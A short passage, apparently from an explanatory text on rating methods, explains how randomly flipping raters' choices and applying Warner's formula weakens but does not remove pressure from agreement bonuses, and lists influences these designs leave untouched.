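Flipping some answers weakens the pressure from agreement scores but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of a 5-cent bonus for matching a colleague, a rater expected to earn 2 cents more by choosing A than by choosing B. If software flips a quarter of everyone's choices before the company compares them, the difference falls to half a cent. A rater who doesn't much care which response wins will still choose A. Deleting names doesn't reduce this pressure.

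None of these designs removes the influence of guidelines, tastes absorbed from colleagues or internalised norms either, because these shape a rater's choice before anyone tosses a coin. Warner's formula corrects the result for the coin tosses, but not for these influences.

These designs also do not recover the opinions of applicants whom a hiring test screened out, or stop a colleague at the next desk from seeing a rater's original choice on the screen before the software can flip it.
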